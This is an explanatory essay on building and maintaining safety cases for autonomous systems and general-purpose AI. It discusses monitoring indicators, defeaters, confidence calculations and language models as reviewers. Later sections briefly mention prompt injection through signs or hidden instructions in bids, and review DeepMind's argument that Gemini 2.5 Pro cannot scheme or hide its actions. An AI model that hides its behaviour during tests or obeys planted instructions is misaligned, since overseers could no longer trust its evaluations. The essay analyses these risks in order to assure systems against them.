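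The threshold has to balance false alarms against missed increases in the true rate. Suppose the engineers expect 5 late recognitions per 1,000 people, and the bus passes 1,000 people every ten days. If they set the threshold at 5, chance alone would push the count above it in 38 per cent of the ten-day periods, and the staff would soon treat the alarm like the buzzer in the train cab. With a threshold of 10, a false alarm would happen about once in two years. The operator would then have an 88 per cent chance of noticing a tripling of the true rate within the first ten days, but only a 42 per cent chance of noticing a doubling.

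Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list the responses UL 4600 leads to. A company can change how it operates, for instance by reducing speed, closing part of the area or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. It can also change the software or the training data, or correct the safety case and the indicators. UL 4600 requires a company that updates its software to consider whether the indicators need updating too. After the wheelchair update, for example, the bus needs 19.5 metres to stop, so an indicator that still counted recognitions at 16 metres as early enough would be useless.

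### Do indicators warn in time?

The most obvious objection to monitoring is that it detects harm only after the harm has begun. UL 4600 partly addresses this by prohibiting companies from relying only on lagging indicators, such as crashes. They must also use leading indicators, such as late recognitions or unexpected emergency stops, which are meant to give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

Leading indicators can work well when a problem builds up gradually. In June 2025, six months before the December power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers had trouble getting an effective response from Waymo's hotline. A limit on emergency callers' waiting time would have given the company a reason to review its staffing then.

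But an indicator covers only part of its claim. If the bus's laser scanner is mounted too high to register someone lying in the road, the count of late recognitions stays at zero no matter how often the detector misses them. Ratiu and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument. They add that a large safety case has too many claims for engineers to monitor them all, that analysts may not find the cause of a breach, and that the response may come too late.

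They propose a second layer of indicators to check the first. One detects losses that happened without any earlier breach lower in the argument. Another detects new breaches of an indicator while analysts are still working on the previous breach, which suggests that the team cannot keep up. Both checks are worthwhile and take little extra work once the data exist, but the check for unpredicted losses can reveal a problem only after a loss has happened.

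A company can also choose indicators that make its system look safer than it is. The airport could raise the threshold to 20, or count only people standing in the road, and the dashboard would turn green. To prevent this, Denney and Pai require an operator who relaxes a safety measure to keep counting failures by the original definition. In their taxiing example, the four failures include cases that the operator had decided to allow. UL 4600 also recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with the harm that later occurred. If late recognitions stay rare while collisions increase, the operator is measuring the wrong thing, though on a single bus that comparison could take decades.

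### Three loops

Burton and McDermid call for observations at all three layers of the complex-systems framework. This gives three monitoring loops, in which different people need to watch for different things at different speeds.

The technical loop runs inside the vehicle and takes seconds. If the bus detects that its lens is dirty or that signal messages are late, it slows down or stops. In the operational loop, the operator and manufacturer study records from the whole service over days or weeks. They can see that late recognitions have become more common since the hotel opened, a trend that no single trip would show.

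The regulatory loop takes months or years. Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal for an "in-use regulator", separate from the approval process, that would analyse data from vehicles on the road. If one manufacturer's vehicles exceeded the target accident rate, the regulator would work with that company. If all makes had the same problem, the regulator might conclude that the technical rules were at fault and revise them. Only someone with data from several companies could distinguish these cases, but the law determines what companies have to report.

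The loops also offer some protection against indicators that make a system look safer than it is. Burton and McDermid want companies to define risk indicators at deployment, with target values based on similar or earlier systems, and to report some of them to the regulator. The targets would have to change as a service grew, because a failure rate that is tolerable for one bus may not be tolerable for ten thousand.

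### Producing the argument as the software is built

A company that releases software every few weeks cannot leave its safety case until the end of development, because development continues after each release. Agile developers work in short cycles and test as they go, and several groups want to produce the safety case the same way.

Kaiser, Soden and colleagues (2025), in *An Agile Approach to Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems*, describe the design, hazards and simulated tests of a motorway-driving system in one linked digital model, and generate a GSN safety case from it. When an engineer changes part of the design, software can follow the links to the affected analyses. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) divides the argument for a self-driving vehicle into smaller cases, possibly more than 150. Engineers fill in spreadsheets, and software draws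 the diagrams from them.

These tools automate clerical work, which should reduce the number of out-of-date safety cases. But if the value of a safety case comes from engineers struggling with the argument, as Bloomfield suggested it might, then an automatically updated case could be accurate without engineers learning anything from it. If a program replaces 16 metres with 19.5 in the stopping claim, engineers may not wonder what else relied on the old detector, as they might have if they had rewritten the claim by hand.

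*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a sensible compromise in which software repeats routine checks and updates low-stakes claims, while engineers review the important claims by hand. But someone still has to decide which claims are important before knowing what the change did, and they might well have classed the lens monitor as routine.

The same question arises when AI agents write the software. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) proposes giving such agents limited authority that people can withdraw. The process would involve identifying the evidence each change needs, assessing whether that evidence is credible, and tracking which parts of the assurance are still valid. People would concentrate on setting limits and judging evidence, which is probably the best use of their effort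 if changes arrive faster than anyone can read them.

### Who can review a case that changes every week?

A safety case has to persuade somebody outside the project, and no regulator can reread a long argument every week. Wagner and Carlan's "live" safety cases make this harder in one respect, because their links always lead to the latest version of a test report. An inspector may approve the bus in March, and by June the evidence in its safety case may consist of reports the inspector has never seen.

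Herd and Heinemann expect that regulators and auditors may prefer periodic summaries and a record of decisions to a live stream of data. A dynamic safety case suits this kind of review because Denney and Pai separate its arguments from the measurements attached to them, and most weeks only the measurements change. An inspector could read the argument once and afterwards review only the claims whose wording had changed, the indicators that had been breached, and engineers' reasons for deciding that an update had no effect. The operator would also have to keep old reports so that investigators could reconstruct the safety case as it stood on the day of an accident.

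Frequent revision can also be a bad sign. Denney and colleagues describe the traditional view that engineers should not often have to update an argument, because one that needs correcting after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. This view is too strict for a bus whose surroundings change, but it is a fair criticism of a company that releases a weak argument and plans to repair it later. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) requires a vehicle in service to have a valid argument at all times. To meet this requirement, the operator has to restrict the bus's operation as soon as a claim becomes doubtful and lift the restriction only after repairing the argument, even if this disrupts the timetable.

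### What has been tried

Published work on dynamic safety cases consists mostly of proposals and demonstrations. Denney and Pai's preliminary tool can import data from simulations or sensors and show which indicators have breached their thresholds. Herd and Heinemann's results come from a simulator, and Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated their second layer of indicators. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* offers argument patterns for robots that work beside people, and proposes using a digital copy of the robot to reduce uncertainty.

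*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a more complete example called SMIRK, an automotive system with a GSN safety case. Software flags camera images unlike those in the training data, and experts review them and follow up. SMIRK is a good demonstration that these parts can work together, but it does not establish that they prevent accidents. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still lists the evolution and auditability of assurance cases among the topics needing research.

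Waymo, which checks each release against its safety case, comes closest to a large-scale trial of keeping a safety case up to date. But nobody has worked out how much of its low crash rate comes from doing this, and how much from better sensors, more training data and cautious driving.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A regulator can avoid reviewing every update by approving a class of updates beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration allows this for medical devices through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect the device's risks and benefits. Once the agency has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan goes through the usual process.

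Such a plan has to be part of the safety argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, including one for systems that change over time. That template has branches for showing that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The last branch is easy to forget, but a good update can still be dangerous if half the fleet receives only part of the file.

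For the bus, a plan might allow the developers to retrain the detector on new pictures, as long as the camera, the route and the speed limits stay the same. Each new version would need a recall of at least 98 per cent at the lower end of its confidence interval. It would also have to respond within half a second and lose no more than half a percentage point of recall in any listed situation, such as dusk. The wheelchair update would fail the response-time test and go to a full review, where somebody might ask about the lens monitor.

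A plan helps because people choose the tests before they know the results or feel pressure from a release date. It suits frequent, familiar changes such as retraining, but helps little with changes nobody foresaw.

A plan can also allow performance to drift. If it lets each version perform half a percentage point worse at dusk than the one before, ten acceptable updates could add up to a loss of five points. The developers should therefore compare every new version with the one the regulator originally approved, as well as with its predecessor. They also need to keep the test pictures up to date, because pictures taken before the hotel opened will not test how well any version recognises hotel guests walking back in the dark.

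## How can a safety case be made to test its own claims?

An operator can update a safety case after every release and still carry forward a mistake from the first draft, because monitoring and change analysis start from existing claims, usually written by someone who hopes they are true. Hawkins proposes a method in which the people writing a safety case challenge each part of the argument as they build it. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, Leveson's most serious objection, and he demonstrates it on an insulin pump.

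### Six stages for an infusion pump

Stage 1 produces the risk argument. Its top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the next level down has one claim for each of three hazards: the patient's blood sugar falls too low, it rises too high, or the pump causes an infection. Hawkins has engineers stop after each level and treat what they have written as a proposal, whereas they would normally continue downwards until every claim rested on evidence.

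In Stage 2, the authors look for ways the proposal could be wrong. They should record a realistic challenge even if they have no evidence for it yet, but Hawkins tells them to leave out trivial ones. In Stage 3, they decide how to respond. They can rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or monitor the pump in use. Hawkins finds five challenges to the first level of the pump's argument:

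| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document does not match the pumps that leave the factory | A confidence argument about who wrote and checked the document |
| A user modifies the pump | A rebuttal, because tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| People use the pump in ways that the user's guide does not describe | An operational argument about training and audits |
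| The list of hazards is incomplete | A confidence argument about how engineers compiled the list, and a scheme for users to report new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which are not on the list | A change that adds the hazard to the list and a claim about it to the argument |

In Stage 4, the engineers carry out these responses, then return to Stage 1 for the next level. Some of the evidence, such as audit reports, won't exist until patients are using the pump, but the engineers can already specify what will need to be collected.

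The allergic reactions show that the engineers' original search missed a hazard already known from other pumps. The confidence argument for the hazard list is based on a rigorous process, qualified people and thorough review, but the engineers could have made the same claims before anyone mentioned allergies. To make the argument convincing, they would also have to explain why their search missed the hazard and what they now do differently, such as reading incident reports on older pumps. Hawkins's example doesn't include these explanations.

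The rebuttal about modified pumps has a different weakness, because the team that designed the pump also judges that nobody can alter it. A single report of a patient altering one would reopen the question. Hawkins recommends keeping answered challenges on file, in a separate view so that they don't clutter the main argument.

Stage 5 is independent review by people who did not help develop the safety case. They may know of accidents elsewhere or notice an unstated assumption. Hawkins proposes reviews at several milestones, because serious problems are expensive to fix once the design is settled. Stage 6 covers monitoring and updates after the pump enters use. If new evidence casts doubt on a claim, the operator may have to restrict the pump or withdraw it while engineers work out the consequences.

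### Why process before notation?

Other researchers have responded to poor safety cases with new notations and software, but GSN can already show a challenge as a dotted arrow and mark a defeated challenge with a cross. Hawkins sees the process as the problem. Most organisations leave challenges to reviewers at the end, so the people writing the safety case concentrate on supporting its claims.

The Nimrod example supports his view. Hazard H73 was on the list and marked as open, and a better diagram would not have made the adviser read the reports. But Hawkins's only evidence for his method is a simple example he constructed himself, and he says that independent developers still need to try it on more complex systems. A team in a hurry could also follow every stage and achieve little, by writing down a few weak challenges and quickly dismissing them.

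### Three kinds of defeater

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt, by what they attack. Suppose the pump's makers claim that it never delivers more than the prescribed dose, and cite tests in which they weighed the fluid it delivered.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
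| Rebutting | The claim | A hospital's records show that one of these pumps gave a double dose |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The testers ran the pump on mains power, but patients use it on batteries |
| Undermining | The evidence | Nobody had calibrated the scale that weighed the doses |

If the hospital's records are right, the claim is false and the makers have to change the pump or the claim. The other two defeaters leave open whether the pump is accurate. New tests on battery power, with a calibrated scale, might show that it is.

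A defeater can also be wrong. If somebody finds a valid calibration certificate for the scale, the certificate defeats the defeater, and the test results count as evidence again.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets stricter rules for the argument itself. Engineers build it from a few standard kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or making a vague term precise. Each step should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are.

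Showing that engineers have controlled three of the pump's hazards does not prove that it is safe, because there may be a fourth. Under Assurance 2.0, the safety case would also include a "side claim" that the list of hazards is complete. That claim needs its own evidence, typically that competent people carefully applied a recognised method of hazard analysis. Such people can still miss a hazard, such as an allergy. The stricter rule doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it puts it in a separate claim that a reviewer is unlikely to overlook.

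Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is:

> weight of evidence = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *b* is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose engineers have rewritten the software for the pump's alarm but cite a test of the old alarm. The old alarm would have passed whether or not the new one works, so *a* equals *b* and the weight is zero. If a working new alarm passes a test 99 per cent of the time and a faulty one passes 10 per cent of the time, a pass has a weight of about 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend asking informally whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, rather than estimating the probabilities. That is sensible, since engineers could see that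 the old test is irrelevant without any numbers.

Assurance 2.0 aims for an "indefeasible" safety case. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) takes the term from the philosophy of knowledge. Only an omniscient person could know that a system is safe, so Rushby asks for a well-justified belief. This requires engineers to have dealt with every doubt they can identify and to be confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

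Engineers don't have to eliminate every doubt about a safety case. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) allow "residual" doubts if engineers have examined them and shown that the risk is insignificant. Small doubts can add up, so engineers also have to consider them together. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

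Until engineers resolve a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Under this rule, the Nimrod's top claim would have been unsupported for as long as hazard H73 stayed open. But the project team could still have closed H73 by declaring the fire risk negligible, much as it actually rated the hazard "Tolerable". As a partial remedy, *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that engineers record why they raised or dismissed each defeater, what they assumed, and how much it could weaken the argument. A reviewer could then see that somebody had dismissed a fire hazard without finishing the analysis.

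Waymo's published approach to safety cases similarly records counter-arguments and limitations beside the claims they affect. This is good practice because an engineer who relies on a claim also sees its limits. For instance, a claim that remote workers answer a robotaxi quickly might carry a note that the response times were measured only on ordinary days. Before the San Francisco power cut, such a note could have prompted somebody to ask about response times on bad days. Outsiders would have to read the entries to judge how rigorous they are.

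Bloomfield and Rushby's most demanding suggestion is a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. This team has an easier task than the team that wrote the safety case because it needs only one strong defeater to succeed. It also has a reason to look for one, unlike the people who want to sell the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby developed this standard mainly for conventional systems such as aircraft controls, which engineers can understand almost completely, unlike the airport bus's person detector. Even for these systems, they say engineers need more experience of how best to find and manage defeaters.

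### Can confidence be a number?

A manager who has to decide whether to release the pump may reasonably ask how confident the engineers are. The simplest calculation multiplies their confidence in each supporting claim. If the argument rests on 20 independent claims and the engineers are 95 per cent sure of each, the result is 36 per cent. Deleting half of the claims raises it to 60 per cent, even though the engineers then have less evidence. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which total 100 per cent for the 20 claims and so leave no confidence at all.

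Bloomfield and Rushby once used both calculations but stopped recommending them for general use. Their 2025 paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, proposes a method that depends on why an argument has several parts. Suppose testing removes 90 per cent of the concerns about the pump's software, and a separate analysis of the code removes 80 per cent. If the two methods miss problems independently of each other, only 2 per cent remain. If the analysis finds nothing that the tests missed, 10 per cent remain. Engineers therefore have to judge how much the methods overlap before they can calculate what share of the concerns remains.

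Where the overlaps are complicated, engineers can use a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which uncertain facts affect which others, with a probability for each combination. Suppose the pump's programmers and testers worked from the same specification, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it sets the maximum dose too high. If it did, the software would deliver the wrong dose and still pass the test, so no number of successful tests would reduce that 5 per cent doubt. A GSN diagram does not normally show such a dependency, so a program that converts the diagram into a network will leave it out unless an engineer adds it.

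Graydon and Holloway's criticism of 12 such methods included a striking example. In one method based on Bayesian networks, they changed only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete:

| Confidence in the list of hazards | Confidence in safety, by the criticised method | By Bloomfield and Rushby's method |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% |

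The criticised method would still give 86 per cent confidence in the system even if engineers were almost certain that their list was incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby get more plausible figures, and say they would never reach the last calculation because reviewers would already have rejected the argument as unsound. That is a fair reply, but it means the worst mistakes are caught by human judgement rather than by the calculation.

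In another example, an argument has two parts with confidence of 95 and 50 per cent, an average of 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger part into ten pieces, each given 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent, though nothing about the system has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each smaller piece of evidence would deserve less confidence than the whole. That answer assumes an honest author, but *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence scores to create an illusion of rigour. It also describes "confidence-inflating" defeaters. An author could invent a dozen easy objections and answer them all to appear thorough.

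The earlier estimate of the detector's recall used subjective logic, a related technique. Bloomfield and Rushby find such methods plausible for judging evidence but unsuitable for the reasoning built on it. Their objection largely doesn't apply to the recall estimate, which concerned evidence.

Numbers can make a bad decision look well founded. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers were worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Verbal estimates can mislead too, as when officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, few participants in surveys and experiments on assurance cases have been very enthusiastic about numerical methods.

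Numbers are most useful for working out what would happen if the argument were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula:

> overall risk = P(argument is right) × risk if it is right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose the safety case concludes that a patient's yearly risk of a fatal overdose is one in a million, and the engineers are 99 per cent confident in it. If they are wrong, the risk might be one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, of which about ten come from the 1 per cent chance that they are wrong. Halving the one-in-a-million risk would hardly reduce the total. The engineers should instead look for mistakes in the argument, or add a safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong. These figures are guesses, but the advice would hold for a wide range of them.

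The manager can't tell from these figures how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves such thresholds to practitioners.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Software can now draft safety arguments and suggest objections to them. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA investigated whether there was "any science behind the buzz". They were responding in part to a roadmap in which the US Federal Aviation Administration expects software to generate certification documents automatically.

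In *LLMs as Judges*, Gerhard Yu and colleagues had four language models review four published assurance cases: two for car software, one for a messaging server and one for a pump that delivers pain relief. The models judged each case against four criteria, including whether a reader could follow the argument and whether it withstood criticism. With three prompt styles and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

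The models gave similar average scores but disagreed about individual cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was below zero in nine of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt. A company with a good review from one model would therefore have little reason to expect the same from another.

Some comments were useful. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that nothing supported the claim that the pump's makers had dealt with overdoses, and suggested what evidence to add. Prompts with step-by-step instructions also produced much more informative reviews than short prompts did. But every model sometimes invented things, such as parts of the argument that did not exist. Some also failed to list all the duplicate labels in a diagram, even when told to look for them, although a few lines of ordinary code could do this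 reliably.

The study could not measure error rates because there was no agreed list of the faults in each case. One researcher rated all the reviews, and no human reviewers did the same task for comparison. The models dated from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so models from late 2026 probably make fewer simple mistakes. To measure error rates, researchers could plant known faults in real safety cases, such as a missing assumption or a test of the wrong version. They could then count the faults that models and people each found, and the false alarms each raised.

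Models may be more useful for finding defeaters than for deciding whether an argument is sound. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested this use in two case studies, and *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk by Viger (2025), described practical experience with it. A foolish objection from a model wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, whereas a wrongly approved argument may let a dangerous pump reach patients. But at 15 minutes each, 200 foolish objections would take an engineer 50 hours, and a tired engineer might dismiss an objection that mattered.

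A language model can draft a smooth paragraph explaining why the list of hazards is complete when nobody has searched for any. When people write badly about something they have not understood, the gaps often show. In his talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asked why he had preferred the "worse" of two safety reports. One possible reason is that a rougher report can show reviewers where its writers had difficulty, and so where to look. Bloomfield also suggested that engineers should have to justify using AI for now, and might one day have to justify not using it.

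A company can guard against empty text by asking the engineer who signs a claim to explain it without notes and to say what result would have changed their mind. It should also avoid using the same model to write an argument and to review it, because a model that overlooked allergies when it drafted the list of hazards may well overlook them again.

### Who is qualified to object?

The people who understand a system best are usually the ones who built it, and they have a stake in its approval. Outside reviewers are freer to object but know less about it. Yu and colleagues point out that people writing safety cases often assume their reviewers know the system as well as they do, which leaves the reviewers confused. Independent reviewers are also of little use if they don't put in the effort, as happened with the Nimrod's adviser.

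Bloomfield and Rushby expect reviewers to check the developers' work and to commission their own analyses where necessary. Reviewers do not have to reconstruct the whole argument. For the bus, an independent reviewer could choose which recordings to replay through the new detector. This takes less knowledge than designing a detector, and it prevents the developers from choosing only the recordings that suit them.

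The expertise can be spread across several people. When Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates for autonomous systems, they held two workshops to look for defeaters, with officials from the Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany. A review of the insulin pump might include a software engineer, a specialist in skin reactions and a nurse who has seen tired patients press the wrong button. Someone also has to look for problems that none of their specialities covers, and few people can do that for machine learning.

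A reviewer who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to please it, as did the consultants Haddon-Cave criticised. A regulator could choose the reviewer and send the company the bill. The company should also have to publish, or at least file, the reviewer's objections with its own replies, so that it cannot quietly replace a critical reviewer with a friendlier one.

Some new systems may have no experts outside the company who understand them well enough to challenge the safety case. A lack of objections is then not evidence of safety. The company could train outside reviewers and give them access, which takes time, or it could base its safety case on something that others can check. For example, an outside engineer could examine the conventional program that limits the bus's speed, even if only the developers knew much about the detector.

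## Does the method carry over to general-purpose AI?

The bus's person detector does one job. Suppose the contractor that answers the bus's requests for help wants to use a large language model to examine pictures from a stopped bus and recommend whether the bus may drive around an obstacle. Such a model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text and images, and it can attempt almost any task described in words. Its developer sells the same model to lawyers, hospitals and schoolchildren, and knows nothing about the airport.

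The contractor could write a safety case for its assistance service, with the model as one component. The developer could also write one for the model itself, arguing that it will not cause a disaster no matter where people use it. AI companies have mostly attempted the second kind.

### What the contractor cannot know

Several assumptions behind a conventional safety case fail for general-purpose AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train such models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what they can do. Nobody specified that the model should read road signs, so there is no requirement to test it against. The model may also have abilities the contractor does not want. If it can read a sign, it may also obey one, so someone could hold up a board telling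 it to approve every request.

The model's behaviour also depends on the text and tools it is given. If the contractor adds "avoid delaying passengers" to the model's standing instructions, the model might approve manoeuvres that it used to refuse. The contractor's test results would then be out of date, even though the model is the same. They would also be out of date if the contractor let the model move the bus rather than only advise.

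Aircraft makers can freeze their software once a regulator has certified it, but the contractor can't do this with a model that runs on its supplier's computers. The supplier may replace the model without notice, and checking the new version is difficult because there may be no agreed right answer. For example, two experienced assistants can disagree about whether a bus should pass a fallen branch.

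Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, accept that conventional engineers also deal with uncertainty, including from human operators and gradual drift. But with general-purpose AI, much more of the uncertainty appears after the developer has finished the model and the customer has written its safety argument.

### The BIG argument

Researchers at York, including several who wrote SACE and AMLAS, have tried to cover both the model and the service in one argument. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls for that argument to be balanced, integrated and grounded.

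A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. Recording everybody who walks past the bus would help engineers find people it missed, but it would also intrude on the privacy of everyone recorded, and the operator has to justify that trade-off. An integrated argument connects ethical, social and technical claims, so a reader can trace a measurement of the model back to the harm it concerns. A grounded argument keeps to established safety practice, such as starting from hazards and requiring more evidence where the risk is greater.

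The argument has four parts:

| Part | What it argues | Example from the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits and remaining risks are fairly shared, and the system does not unduly limit people's autonomy | Pedestrians who never ride the bus do not bear most of the risk |
| AI system | The whole system is safe inside and outside its operating context | The bus stays safe when the language model gives bad advice |
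| Purpose-specific model | A model built for one job meets its safety requirements | The detector finds people at dusk |
| General-purpose model | The model's abilities do not lead to unacceptable outcomes | The language model does not help anyone to attack the mobile network |

The ethics part adapts four principles of medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. SACE supplies the system part, and AMLAS supplies the part on purpose-specific models. One ethics argument can depend on several systems, and each system can depend on several models. If a company adapts a general model to a particular job, it can link the argument for the general model to the argument for the adapted one.

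Habli and colleagues illustrate how the method applies to a narrow model, using software that recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can be dangerous. The software recommended large jumps in 35 per cent of cases, whereas clinicians had made them in 3 per cent of the same cases. Researchers changed the training to penalise large jumps, and the software's figure fell to 8 per cent. A reader can trace this argument from a clinical harm to a term in the training formula. However, the result comes from records of past patients and does not show that patients would recover sooner.

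A general-purpose model has no single harm to start from. Habli and colleagues agree with AI developers that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. They adapt a structure that Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which the developer argues, for each ability, either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. Habli and colleagues would judge whether the model is safe only once somebody had chosen a use for it.

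This division of work is sensible because the developer knows the model and the contractor knows about buses. But evidence that a model cannot help to build a weapon does not show whether it misjudges fallen branches. The contractor has to establish that itself, and under AMLAS it would also have to justify training data it has never seen.

The general-purpose part is also the least developed. Habli and colleagues say that such arguments have yet to receive independent scrutiny and call for case studies of actual systems. Each of their examples illustrates one part of the argument, and none covers every part that would apply to a general-purpose model. The University of York's launch announcement, *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025), was therefore premature in calling BIG a "sustainable, scalable and practical solution".

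### Templates and a tender

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types, from which an author can assemble a safety case. The claim may be that a system is safe outright, at least as safe as something else, safe within stated limits, or safe because it lacks some ability. They also offer four larger patterns for common difficulties: abilities discovered during testing, the absence of a right answer, frequent updates, and numerical thresholds that may conflict.

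The pattern for situations without a right answer was tried on a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two officials normally score each bid independently and then settle their differences. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the officials. The safety case claims that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one.

To support this claim, the researchers prepared 200 synthetic tenders and had them assessed by pairs of humans and by pairs made up of a human and the model. The average rate of inconsistency was 3.0 per cent for the human pairs and 2.8 per cent for the human-model pairs, both below the 5 per cent limit the researchers had set. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the new process.

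The figures do not support such a firm conclusion. On 200 tenders, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender. If each tender counted as either consistent or inconsistent, a measured rate of 2.8 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.3 to 6 per cent, so the test could not rule out a rate above the limit. The limit is also looser than the claim, because a process with a rate of 4.9 per cent would pass despite being much less consistent than two humans.

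Agreement between the reviewers also doesn't show that a decision is good, since both may prefer a polished bid from an incompetent supplier. The researchers define the change in risk across nine dimensions, including security, privacy and fairness, but give a comparative figure only for inconsistency. The test also had no bidders competing for a contract. A real bidder might hide an instruction to the model in its documents, and synthetic tenders based on old scoring rules would be unlikely to contain one.

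The study shows that someone can fill in the template for a realistic decision. The template required the authors to name a comparison and a limit, which made the weaknesses of their argument easy to find. But nobody compared the result with a safety case written without the template, or checked whether people outside the research team could use it.

### What developers mean by a safety case

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI developers and the researchers around them have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They are particularly concerned that developers typically train a model, test it for dangerous abilities and only then argue that it is safe to release. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are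 tested they do not crash".

Feakins and colleagues also object to how developers choose hazards. Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only when it can do that much harm. Engineers conventionally identify a hazard before assessing its severity. A safety case limited to catastrophes would not cover a model that occasionally causes a bus to hit a pedestrian.

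Some of their complaints are about how these safety cases are constructed. In one published template, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports it. They also point out that none of the work they list on these safety cases had been formally peer reviewed.

Developers have good reasons to test a finished model. They discover many of its abilities only after training, so they cannot analyse every ability at the design stage. Some abilities would be dangerous in almost any use, so it is efficient for the developer to check for them once, before thousands of customers get access. It is also easier to argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe than that it has good intentions. But these reasons do not justify leaving earlier decisions out of the safety case. For instance,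 a developer decides what goes into the training data and could explain what it removed and why.

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates both sides. Its argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and also to understand its own situation.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

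*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found the safety case unusually explicit by industry standards. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a research team or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind had commercial reasons to improve, yet DeepMind did not specify which results would invalidate it. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on release.

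The reviewers challenged the first step with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing bad code. In each case, a single change passed ordinary checks without any deception. Knight Capital is the weaker example, since its loss fell below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. But the CrowdStrike crash alone casts doubt on DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

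The review supports Feakins and colleagues on context, because the shuttle operator had to define it before claiming anything about its bus. However, their alternative is only a sketch. It covers two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that conceals its aims. For each, it divides the controls into development, deployment and later monitoring. The evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular system. The top claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", also has the narrow scope they criticise in others.

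### Accidents and adversaries

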